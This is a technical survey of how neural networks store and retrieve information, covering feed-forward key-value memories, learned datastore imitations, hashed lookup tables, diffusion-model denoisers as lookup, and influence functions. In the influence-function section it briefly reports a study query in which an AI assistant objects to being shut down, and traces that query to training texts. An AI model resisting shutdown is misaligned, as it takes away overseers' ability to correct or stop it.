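The stored answers come entirely from the prompt. If the prompt contains "bus" instead of "car", the same step fetches information about the bus, without any change to the weights. Training sets the three matrices, which determine what counts as similar and what information a match passes on. When a prompt contains worked examples, attention can in principle blend their answers as a kernel smoother would, but it can't look up a training example that isn't in the prompt.

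Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory for Large Language Models*, classify attention as short-term memory. It keeps a detailed record of every token, but the record grows with the text and lasts only as long as the context. Other positive similarity functions can replace the exponential used in attention. *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (2023) notes that the choice of function is a way to build assumptions about the data into a transformer.

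### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

A feed-forward layer processes one token's vector x at a time. Leaving out constants, its output is

FF(x) = Σᵢ σ(kᵢ·x) vᵢ

Here σ suppresses most negative inputs, and kᵢ and vᵢ come from the layer's two weight matrices. The formula resembles attention without the division, but these keys and values are weights, so they stay the same for every prompt.

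Geva and colleagues proposed this reading in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021). Human readers found recognizable patterns in the training passages that most strongly activated individual keys. Keys in lower layers tended to respond to surface features, such as a shared last word, and keys in upper layers to shared meaning. The values paired with upper-layer keys also favored tokens likely to come next.

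*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that supports the idea. Dai and colleagues identified "knowledge neurons" tied to particular facts. Meng and colleagues traced the recall of facts to certain feed-forward layers, then changed individual facts by editing the weights there.

Changing a fact by editing a layer is only limited evidence that the layer stores that fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues found that they could change a fact by editing layers other than the ones where tracing had located it. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu and colleagues used the same editing methods to change grammatical behavior. They called it an oversimplification at best to say that these layers store facts like a key-value memory.

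The formula can't settle the dispute, because it fits any network with one hidden layer. For example, a network with two hidden units that adds the positive parts of two numbers has the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with the value 1, but it computes a rule without storing any facts.

Recall also takes more than one layer. Cheng and colleagues reproduce an example in which researchers translated a model's internal vector for the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into text at successive layers. The text described a country in the United Kingdom in the first two layers, a royal title by the fourth, and Diana herself only at the sixth. Attention has to combine the words before any layer can retrieve stored facts about the person.

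### Training a network to imitate a datastore

The experiments on nearest-neighbor language models left open whether a network's weights could replace the datastore. Small networks trained on the stored vectors and next tokens recovered only about half of the datastore's benefit on Wikipedia text. In *MLP Memory*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025) instead trained a network to predict the probabilities that the nearest neighbors produce.

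They first search the datastore for every training context, leaving out the context's own entry, and save the resulting probabilities p_kNN. A stack of feed-forward layers then receives the language model's context vector and learns to output similar probabilities, p_mem. Its loss for a context whose true next token is w is

L = β · KL(p_kNN ‖ p_mem) + (1 − β) · (−log p_mem(w))

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_kNN log(p_kNN / p_mem), which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The second is the ordinary next-token prediction loss. At prediction time, the system mixes p_mem with the base model's probabilities, as a nearest-neighbor language model does, but without a search.

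Suppose the neighbors give Paris a probability of 0.788 and Lyon 0.212, the network gives them 0.6 and 0.3, and the correct token is Paris. The divergence is 0.141 and the ordinary loss is 0.511, so with β = 0.5 the total is 0.326. Apart from a constant, this is the same as ordinary training with a softened target of 0.894 for Paris and 0.106 for Lyon instead of 1 and 0. The neighbors therefore provide information about other plausible continuations that a single training token can't.

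Wei and colleagues built a datastore of Wikipedia text and trained a one-billion-parameter memory on it, with β = 0.4. The table gives average scores on five question-answering tests.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 32.81 | 32.12 |
| Nearest-neighbor datastore | 33.16 | 32.57 |
| Retrieved documents in the prompt | 32.94 | 33.38 |
| MLP Memory | 35.38 | 36.06 |

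The network trained to imitate the datastore did better than the datastore itself. One possible reason is that this memory is a second trained network, and averaging two networks usually helps.

A control in a related paper separates the two effects. In *Memory Decoder*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same loss to train a complete small transformer, which reads the text itself instead of receiving a vector from the base model. Mixing its predictions with those of the smallest GPT-2 model lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 from 24.89 to 13.36, compared with 15.62 for a datastore. Mixing in a network of the same size that had only ordinary training on that text lowered it to 15.95. Ordinary training was therefore enough for more than three quarters of the improvement, and training on the neighbors' probabilities added the remaining 2.59 points.

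The memory does not copy its teacher exactly. For a passage listing the actor Derek Jacobi, the base model gave "Jacobi" a probability of 0.1 percent, the neighbors gave it 9 percent and the memory gave it 69 percent. For the more predictable word "on" in another passage, the base model gave 46 percent, the neighbors 8 percent and the memory 40 percent. In both of these hand-picked examples, the memory gave the correct token far more probability than the neighbors did, as the next-token part of the loss encourages.

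Cao and colleagues tried several other losses without success. The divergence penalizes giving too little probability to tokens that the neighbors support. They suggest that it works because it heavily penalizes probability on tokens that the neighbors rule out, but those tokens add nothing to the divergence, since their p_kNN is zero.

### Where a larger memory helps

*Memory Decoder at Scale* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, July 2026) applied the method to a datastore of 207 billion tokens. It paired Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million parameters, with a memory of 6.9 billion parameters. Adding the memory raised the model's average score on 17 benchmarks from 29.86 to 37.34. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model scored slightly lower, at 37.24, though the smaller model and its memory have 39 percent fewer parameters in total.

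Most of that jump comes from adding a large language model. The memory started as a copy of Pythia-6.9B, which alone averages 36.30, about one point below the pair. The memory then trained on another 300 billion tokens. Measured as parameters times training tokens, the pair took about 18 percent more training than the 12-billion-parameter model, not counting the computation for the searches.

Comparing pairs of models of equal size shows more clearly which kinds of test improve. The averages below are for seven general tests of language, commonsense and science, and eight tests that Wei and colleagues class as knowledge-intensive. The seven general tests include LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning.

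| Size of model and of memory | General tests | Knowledge tests | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 55.5 → 56.7 | 11.9 → 14.0 | 22.4 → 22.7 |
| 2.8 billion | 57.3 → 58.6 | 12.7 → 14.9 | 21.7 → 22.0 |
| 6.9 billion | 60.5 → 61.6 | 15.6 → 17.4 | 23.0 → 23.0 |

Scores on the knowledge tests rose more, especially relative to their low starting points. Some of those tests also require combining facts, such as HotpotQA, whose questions draw on more than one article. The HotpotQA score for the largest pair rose from 9.0 to 11.8. The LogiQA results are weak evidence about reasoning, because every score is below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers.

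The model and the memory also don't separate reasoning from storage as cleanly as the design suggests. For the largest pair, the best mixing weight was 1 on HotpotQA and two other tests, which means using the memory's output alone. The best weight on LogiQA was 0, which leaves the memory out entirely.

Ordinary extra training explains only part of the benefit. On a set of biology tasks, Qwen3-1.7B scored 5.39 alone, 13.00 when mixed with a second network given ordinary training on biology text, and 23.21 when mixed with a memory of the same size that took the same compute to train. On legal tasks, the scores were 26.86, 29.10 and 30.78, respectively. But the neighbor probabilities came from a model with four billion parameters, so the memory may have benefited from how a larger model represents similarity between contexts.

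### Tables addressed by the last few words

Cheng and colleagues build a lookup into the network. At each position, their module, Engram, applies hash functions to the last two tokens and to the last three. Each hash function is a fixed formula that turns a sequence of tokens into a row number, and Engram fetches the vector stored in that row of a large table. It uses eight hash functions for each length because a single function sometimes gives unrelated phrases the same row number. Training sets the contents of the rows along with the network's other weights.

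The address depends only on the exact words, apart from details such as capitalization, so the fetched vector e is the same in every context. A gate then decides how much of it to use:

gate = sigmoid(h · k / √d)

The key k is a learned transformation of e, and h is the model's current vector for the token. The model rescales both vectors before computing the score, which the sigmoid turns into a number between 0 and 1. The gate can close if the fetched vector does not fit the context. In examples that Cheng and colleagues inspected, the gate opened most at the ends of fixed phrases and names, such as "Alexander the Great".

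One experiment compared two mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and send each token through a few of them. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters and used 3.8 billion for each token. The second had fewer experts and used the freed 5.7 billion parameters for lookup tables.

| Test | Without tables | With tables | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
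| PopQA (short facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |
| TriviaQA (short facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 58.4 | 60.6 | 2.2 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 3.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 3.7 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |

The lookup tables improved reasoning more than recall of short facts, though one might expect the opposite. Cheng and colleagues explain that the tables reduce the need for early layers to recognize familiar phrases, which leaves more layers for other processing. As evidence, they found that the vectors at layer 5 of the model with tables were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the model without them.

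With the tables switched off after training, the model kept only 29 to 44 percent of its performance on factual tests but 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt. Suddenly removing the tables disrupts a network trained to use them, but the contrast is too large to attribute to that disruption alone. On TriviaQA, the model kept 29 percent of its performance, but with the tables on it had scored only 1.9 points higher than a model trained without them. The model trained without tables must therefore have stored most of the same facts in its ordinary weights.

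With the total number of parameters fixed, loss was lowest when the tables received 20 to 25 percent of the parameters not used for a given token. Above that share, the benefit of larger tables no longer made up for having fewer experts.

### When the lookup gets in the way

In *Memory Is Not Always Needed* (August 2026), Bi, Chen and colleagues added Engram modules to two existing models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, and tested them on biology and chemistry. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on questions about laboratory protocols rose from 0.46 to 0.53. Its score for ordering the steps of a protocol stayed at 0.22, and its accuracy on molecular understanding fell from 0.63 to 0.56.

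The effect also depended on which questions a model found difficult. Among questions that a model answered inconsistently across repeated attempts, memory raised scores by about 2 points in biology and lowered them by about 4 in chemistry. Placing memory in late layers worked best for finding errors in protocols, and placing it in middle layers worked best for answering questions about them. Models did best on the ordering task without memory.

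Bi and colleagues then designed a router, a set of rules that uses features of the question to decide whether to consult the memory, in which layers and how strongly. In the settings they reported, the router did better than consulting the memory for the same share of questions chosen at random. However, they tuned the rules separately for each task and model, and many of the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. The study also doesn't test Engram as Cheng and colleagues used it. They trained the model with the tables from the start, so its other layers could adapt to them.

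### From stored examples to weights

Wei and colleagues' Wikipedia datastore took 40 terabytes for five billion tokens, or about 8,000 bytes per token. The network that replaced it took four gigabytes, less than one byte per token, so it has no room for a separate vector for each context and has to treat many contexts alike. A set of weights can thus produce predictions similar to those from a list of examples without storing each example. In that sense, explicit and parametric memory can hold the same kind of information, though they store it differently.

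The two match closely on contexts from the training datastore. Wei and colleagues found that a biology memory's most probable token agreed with the neighbors' choice in 87 percent of 1,024 such contexts. This result does not establish how well the imitation holds for contexts unlike any stored one.

A network can compress text into its weights without abstracting from it. Given the start of a training example, the biology memory reproduced the next 16 tokens exactly in 49.7 percent of cases, compared with 42.4 percent for a network trained normally on the same text. Learning from neighbors increased both the network's accuracy and its verbatim recall of training text.

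Zhoubian and colleagues distinguish explicit memory from ordinary weights by how a system uses the memory, not by whether it consists of parameters. In practice, this difference affects deletion. Deleting an entry from a datastore guarantees that no later lookup will use it, but a network trained to imitate the datastore has no single entry to delete.

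## Image generators and the exact lookup solution

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. The exact solution to their ordinary training problem is a lookup, because it is a weighted average of the training images. Nobody chose this target deliberately, whereas researchers do choose a lookup as the target when they train a network to imitate a datastore. We can write this solution down and compare it with what trained networks do.

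### The best possible denoiser

A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps until an image remains. To train one, engineers add Gaussian noise of size σ to a training image x and train a network, the denoiser, to recover x from the noisy version y. They minimize the squared error over many noise levels.

With n training images, y could have come from any of them. By Bayes' rule, the probability wᵢ that it came from image xᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²), so nearby images are likelier sources. If the denoiser outputs D, its expected squared error is

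Σᵢ wᵢ ‖D − xᵢ‖²

The slope of this error is 2 Σᵢ wᵢ(D − xᵢ), which is zero when D is the weighted average of the training images:

D(y) = Σᵢ xᵢ exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σᵢ exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

The weights are a softmax, meaning exponentials divided by their sum. The weighted average is a Gaussian kernel smoother of width σ in which the training images are both the stored inputs and the stored answers. Unlike a path kernel, it does not depend on how training went, so we can compute it without training a network.

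Suppose the training set has two one-pixel images, −1 and +1, the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.5, and the input is 0.2. The squared distances from the input to the images are 1.44 and 0.64. Dividing these by 2σ² = 0.5 gives 2.88 and 1.28, and the exponentials of their negatives are 0.056 and 0.278. Normalizing these gives weights of 0.168 and 0.832, so the best output is 0.832 − 0.168 = 0.664.

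That output is not a training image, but the generating process continues. In a simple version of the process, each halving of the noise moves the input halfway to the denoiser's output. The first halving moves the input from 0.2 to 0.432 and lowers the noise level to 0.25, where the weight on +1 is above 99.999 percent. Further halvings move the input to 0.716, 0.858 and on toward 1, while a starting input of −0.2 would have ended at −1.

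Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe this as a feedback loop. The closer the input gets to one training image, the more weight that image receives and the more strongly it attracts the input. Copying is unavoidable because the generating process exactly reverses the process of adding noise, which started from the training images. Because of the curse of dimensionality, no realistic training set is dense enough for the copies to approximate the full range of possible images.

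In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) point out how much this differs from predicting labels. A kernel machine can fit every training pair in modular addition and still answer every new pair correctly, whereas a diffusion model that solves its training problem exactly cannot generate anything new. A useful model has to generate images that are both new and realistic, since a model that outputs pure noise also never copies.

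### Networks trained on separate images

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained pairs of U-Nets on non-overlapping sets of face photographs, then gave both networks in each pair the same starting noise. With up to 100 training images each, the networks reproduced images from their own training sets. With 1,000, they generated distorted versions of training images. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly the same face, and it did not resemble the images in either training set.

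Lookup over whole images can't produce this result, because the two networks shared no training images. A denoiser splits each noisy image into patterns, keeps those that stand out from the noise, and shrinks the rest. Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute the result to the patterns that trained networks use, which were waves running along the outlines in the image and across its smooth areas. The networks used such waves even on artificial images for which other patterns would have worked better, so this tendency does not come only from the data.

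A simpler explanation may account for much of the agreement. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, compared networks trained on separate sets of 30,000 faces with the best linear denoiser:

D(y) = μ + C(C + σ²I)⁻¹(y − μ)

The linear denoiser uses only the average training image μ and the covariance matrix C, which records how pixels vary together. Large random samples of faces have almost the same μ and C, so the linear denoisers for the two sets generated almost the same images. These images also looked similar to those from the networks. When Wang and colleagues divided the data so that the averages or variances differed, the networks generated much less similar images.

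For the training images −1 and +1, the average is 0 and the variance is 1, so the linear denoiser turns the input 0.2 into 0.2 / 1.25 = 0.16 instead of 0.664. When used as a generator, it produces values from a bell curve around 0, most of them unlike either training image. Shared averages therefore can't explain everything that makes the networks' faces realistic. But they can explain why two networks agree, so that agreement is weaker evidence of abstraction than it first appears.

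The amount of data needed for novelty also depends on the network. In *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models*, a 2026 study, the share of novel samples rose from 34 to 100 percent for one U-Net and from 17 to 84 percent for a larger one as the training set grew from 512 to 1,024 examples. The training budget was fixed, so the networks went through the smaller sets more times, which partly determines how much data novelty requires.

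### Lookup over patches

Kamb and Ganguli kept the lookup but gave it the two restrictions of a convolutional network, a limited neighborhood for each output pixel and the same rule at every position. The best denoiser under these restrictions has a formula too. For the pixel at position p, it is

D(y)ₚ = Σᵤ wᵤ · (central pixel of u), with wᵤ proportional to exp(−‖yₚ − u‖² / 2σ²)

Here yₚ is the patch of the noisy image around p, u runs over all patches of that size in the training images, and the weights add up to 1. Each pixel has its own weights, so distant parts of one image can come from different training images. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic. They prove that if the generating process converges, every pixel ends up equal to the central pixel of the training patch that best matches its surroundings.

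Suppose the training set has one all-black image and one all-white image. Lookup over whole images can generate only those two. Lookup over patches of 3 by 3 pixels can generate any black-and-white image in which each pixel has the majority color of the patch around it. It can generate an image that is half black and half white, because a pixel at the border shares its color with six of the nine pixels in its patch. It can't generate a single white pixel on a black background, because the other eight pixels in that pixel's patch are black. The number of images it can generate grows exponentially with image size.

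To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to the formula and to trained networks, then compared the resulting images pixel by pixel. The table gives the median r², which is 1 for a perfect match.

| Dataset | ResNet | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.90 |

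The reported scores for the best-predicted model on each dataset are 0.94 to 0.96. For the U-Net on faces, the best version of the theory uses only patches from the same position in the training images, which makes sense because eyes and mouths tend to appear in the same places.

The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can turn into a leg regardless of how many legs are elsewhere. Reproducing these mistakes is strong evidence for the theory, although Kamb and Ganguli set the patch size at each stage by measuring the trained networks. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* describes a similar way of combining local lookups, which also matched trained networks more closely than earlier methods did.

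### When copying begins

A U-Net can be flexible enough to represent the lookup over whole images, so restrictions on its design do not fully explain why it generates new images. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) found that training time matters too. They trained U-Nets on 128 to 32,768 small grayscale images of faces and counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

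For a network with four million parameters, image quality leveled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies of training images began to appear after about 300 steps per training image, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and three million for 10,000. Stopping training between these two points gives good images without copies. By these figures, a network trained on fewer than about 300 images would start producing copies before image quality leveled off.

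Bonnaire and colleagues found that larger training sets delay copying even when every step uses every image, so the delay is not only due to the network seeing each image less often. They attribute it to the lookup solution being very jagged at low noise. For example, with the training images −1 and +1 and noise 0.1, the best output jumps from −0.995 to 0.995 as the input rises from −0.03 to 0.03. Networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and the smooth part of the solution is much the same for any large sample of faces. They learn the details that identify individual training images later. In a simplified model whose first layer stays random, Bonnaire and colleagues derived this delay from the eigenvalues that set the speed of learning, as in lazy training.

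Doubling the network's width halved both the training time it needed to generate good images and the time before it began copying training images. If the training set is large enough for the network's size, the network can't represent the lookup and never memorizes, however long it trains.

Marion and Wu consider it mostly settled that large diffusion models rarely copy training images because memorization takes longer with larger datasets and training stops long before it happens. For them, the main open question is what the models learn before that point. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, standard measures of image quality gave nearly the same values whether generated images were compared with training images or test images, even as a model went from producing new images to producing copies, so a good quality score is not evidence that a model generalizes.

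*Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) cites evidence that a model can overfit its training objective and still generate new images rather than copies of its training images. Bonnaire and colleagues likewise saw the error on test images start to rise some time before the model produced copies.

### Where the restriction to patches comes from

Kamb and Ganguli attribute the use of small patches to the convolutional design, but Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, trace it to the images. They found that the best linear denoiser, which is not convolutional, also relies mostly on nearby pixels, because nearby pixels in photographs are strongly correlated. On specialized datasets, it used a very different pattern of pixels. A lookup formula based on these correlations matched trained networks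 better than earlier formulas with hand-designed patches.

Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, argue that neither explanation is enough. They trained versions of one U-Net on the same 1,000 faces:

| Change to the U-Net | Generated images |
|---|---|
| None (three pooling layers) | New and fairly realistic |
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies |
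| Two pooling layers | Distorted |
| Fewer channels | Blurred |

Adding a pooling layer widens the area that affects each output pixel, because the layer shrinks the image inside the network. Every row used the same data, so the data can't explain the differences in what the models generated. Patch size can't explain all of them either, because reducing the number of channels leaves it unchanged. The training set was small, and larger ones might make some of these choices matter less.

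Lookup over patches also turns into copying when the patches are too large. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, place the threshold where the information that a noisy patch provides about its source image equals the logarithm of the number of training images. For 10,000 training images, that is about 13.3 bits. A patch that provides 10 bits leaves roughly ten training images plausible, and the formula blends them. If the patch provides more than 13.3 bits, the formula picks out a single image.

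Hunt and colleagues illustrate this by removing noise from two images, one from the training set and one new. Patches 5 pixels wide gave poor results on both, and patches 7 pixels wide worked best on the new image. At a width of 15, the formula restored the training image perfectly but did badly on the new one. The best patches are about as large as they can be before the formula starts copying training images.

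### Models with attention

Attention lets distant parts of an image affect each other, which the patch theory excludes. Kamb and Ganguli nevertheless compared their formula with a published U-Net that includes attention layers. The median r² on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for lookup over whole images. In many cases, the network seemed to turn the formula's mosaic into a recognizable object against a smoother background.

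Hunt and colleagues found a closer match early in training. They trained U-Nets with attention and diffusion transformers, which split an image into patches and process them as a language model processes tokens, on 10,000 images from each dataset. This time they chose the formula's patch sizes by testing it on held-out images, without fitting them to the networks. The table gives the median r² after 30 and 400 passes through the data.

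| Dataset | Transformer | U-Net with attention |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.905 → 0.869 | 0.893 → 0.866 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.906 → 0.881 | 0.901 → 0.870 |
| MNIST | 0.899 → 0.812 | 0.847 → 0.800 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.935 → 0.918 | 0.929 → 0.916 |

The match weakened in every case, and Hunt and colleagues note that the images changed more visibly than one would expect from the scores. The scores aren't enough to determine what replaced the patch lookup. A high score also isn't proof that a network performs such a lookup, since the linear denoiser stores no patches and still generates images similar to a network's.

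*How Do DiTs Denoise?* (Kang, Chen and Cheng, 2026) examines how diffusion transformers differ from the patch formulas. The formulas use the same neighborhood for every image at a given position and noise level, while attention can select different parts for each image. To test whether this helps, Kang and colleagues let a trained model use only selected parts of a noisy image and measured how quickly its error fell as they added more. At low noise, the parts with the most attention worked better than any fixed choice, but at high noise the nearest parts worked as well or better. The parts selected using one model's attention also helped a separately trained model more than three times its size.

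On their account, attention gathers the relevant context, and the feed-forward layers then predict the clean patch from learned keys and values. In one test, they fine-tuned a face-generating model on a related set of faces and copied some of the new weights back into the original. The generated faces stayed close to the original style when they copied the weights that choose the context, but moved toward the new style when they copied the feed-forward weights along with those that process the chosen context. Those weights therefore held much of what the model had learned about appearance. As in language models, the key-value form does not show that each entry stores a training example.

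## Tracing a language model's answers to training examples

The exact lookup solution for an image generator gives every training image a weight. Nobody can write down such weights for a language model's answer, but researchers can use gradients to estimate which training texts the answer depends on. The tangent kernel, a dot product of gradients, estimates how training on one text changes the model's output on another. Researchers use the same mathematics to estimate how an answer would change if a given text had been missing from the training data.

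### Influence functions

Retraining the model once for every text would settle the matter, at an impossible cost. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them into deep learning from robust statistics. Suppose training has minimized the average loss over N examples, and we give one example z a small extra weight ε. At the new minimum the slope must again be zero, which determines how the model's weights w move:

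dw/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by the gradient at a query q gives the influence of z on q:

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Removing z changes its weight by −1/N, so it raises the loss at q by about 1/N times the influence.

Fitting the earlier line f(x) = wx to the training pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 7) gives a best w of 31/14 and a prediction of 22.1 at x = 10. According to the formula, removing the third pair should lower that prediction by 0.77. Refitting without the pair gives w = 2 and lowers it by 2.14. The estimate is too small because the formula extrapolates from a tiny change in the pair's weight in the fit, and removing one of three pairs is a large change.

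If the third answer is 6 instead of 7, the line fits all three pairs exactly, so every loss gradient is zero and so is every influence. Influence measures the effect of removing an example, and zero is correct here because any two of the pairs still give w = 2. An example that others duplicate can therefore have no influence even if it contributes to the kernel-machine sum, where the third pair supplied 90/7 of the prediction of 20.

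### A kernel with its own metric

When the loss curves upward in every direction, H⁻¹ has a square root, and the influence equals the dot product of H^(−1/2)∇L(q) and H^(−1/2)∇L(z), so it is a kernel whose features are rescaled gradients. Directions of high curvature, which the training data already constrain tightly, contribute little. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, agreement between two gradients in the first direction counts for a hundredth as much as in the second.

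Khanna, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels*, used an older similarity measure, the Fisher kernel, to trace a model's predictions to training examples. The kernel compares the gradients of two examples' log-probabilities, weighted by the inverse of a matrix that describes how such gradients vary across the data. Their method includes influence functions as a special case.

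Such a kernel depends on the trained model, so it can differ greatly from ordinary resemblance. Koh and Liang compared two classifiers of dogs and fish on a test image that both got right. One used a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels, and the influence of training images fell with their pixel distance from the test image, to almost nothing for distant ones. The other used features from Inception, a large image network. Koh and Liang concluded that the two classifiers reached the same correct predictions in very different ways.

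### Approximations for large models

Language models violate the assumptions behind the formula. Their training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and at that point H may have no inverse or the loss may curve downward in some directions. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, replaced H with G + λI. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which approximates H by treating the model's output as linear in its weights, and the damping term λI guarantees an inverse. With this change, the estimate predicts the local effect of nudging the finished model toward an example, with a penalty on changes to its weights and other outputs, rather than the effect of retraining from scratch.

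For a model with a billion weights, G has 10¹⁸ entries. An approximation called EK-FAC treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's matrix from two smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then needs two matrices of a million entries each instead of one with a trillion. Grosse and colleagues also left out the attention weights.

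Computing the gradients of the training texts still takes about as much compute as pretraining itself. The team scanned a sample of at least 10 million sequences and shared the work among many queries. Searching only texts that share words with the query would have taken less compute, but it would have missed any influence that does not depend on shared words.

### Influence in models of different sizes

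Grosse and colleagues studied four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. One query was a dialogue in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential training sequences shared short strings with the query, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. For the largest model, the most influential sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer is reluctant to lose its human companions, and the second described a man struggling to survive in a desert.

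The same trend appeared across languages. In the smallest model, English sequences that influenced an English query had almost no influence on its Korean and Turkish translations, but their influence on the translations grew with model size.

Word order affected the influence of training examples even in the largest model. Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and asked for the name. Training sentences that gave the description before the name had a strong influence, even when reworded. Sentences that gave the name first had much less influence, and deleting the description from them made no difference. This fits the later finding that models often can't reverse a fact held in their weights. The influence estimates are local, though, and could miss a way of learning reversals that takes many training steps.

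In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences supplied between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query, and no single text dominated. For famous quotations, the top sequences always contained the quoted passage, which was a useful check on the method. Ordinary answers showed no such copying from their top sequences.

### Documents with answers and documents with procedures

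Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same method to compare recall with reasoning. They ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The mathematical questions involved simple tasks, such as two-step arithmetic or finding the slope between two points.

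| Finding | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method for finding slopes in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The larger model's factual figure may be lower because it was asked more obscure questions. Some of the factual answers appeared in Spanish or Portuguese documents, which extends the finding about languages.

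A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to other slope questions with different numbers. Factual questions mostly showed no such correlation, and neither did control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason by combining procedures from many documents rather than retrieving an answer.

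If reasoning draws on a broad set of documents, influence should be spread more evenly across documents for reasoning questions than for factual ones. In the larger model, however, it was slightly more concentrated for reasoning, which Ruis and colleagues say may be noise. They also concede that a sample of 2.5 billion tokens could have missed a few rare documents that mattered most, though they think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

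### The charge of instability

These findings depend on the accuracy of the influence estimates. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found the estimates fairly accurate in shallow networks but often wrong in deep and wide ones. The results also depended on weight decay and the choice of test example. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to approximation errors, training that may not have converged, and the more basic problem that a change in a model's parameters need not produce a matching change in its behavior.

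Randomness in training also makes tracing harder, because two runs on the same data produce different models and the data cannot explain the difference. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) therefore redefines influence as a change in the distribution of models that retraining could produce.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the random choices in training and computes each example's influence exactly. It gives every training example an adjustable weight, then applies the chain rule backward through every training step to get the derivative of the final output with respect to each weight. Ilyas and Engstrom tested the method by removing random subsets of 1 percent of the data, retraining, and comparing the predicted and actual losses. For a small image network, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language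 model fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

So the idea of influence still applies to deep networks, and the main problem is the usual approximations. The studies of Grosse and Ruis relied on those approximations, so this does little to support their findings. The exact calculation also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data. Each query takes about as much computation as training, although *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends the calculation to many queries.

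### Retraining without the chosen texts

The most direct check on an attribution is to remove the texts it identifies and retrain the model. Ruis and colleagues did this for a model fine-tuned on reasoning and reading comprehension, and accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed random documents or those with the most similar gradients.

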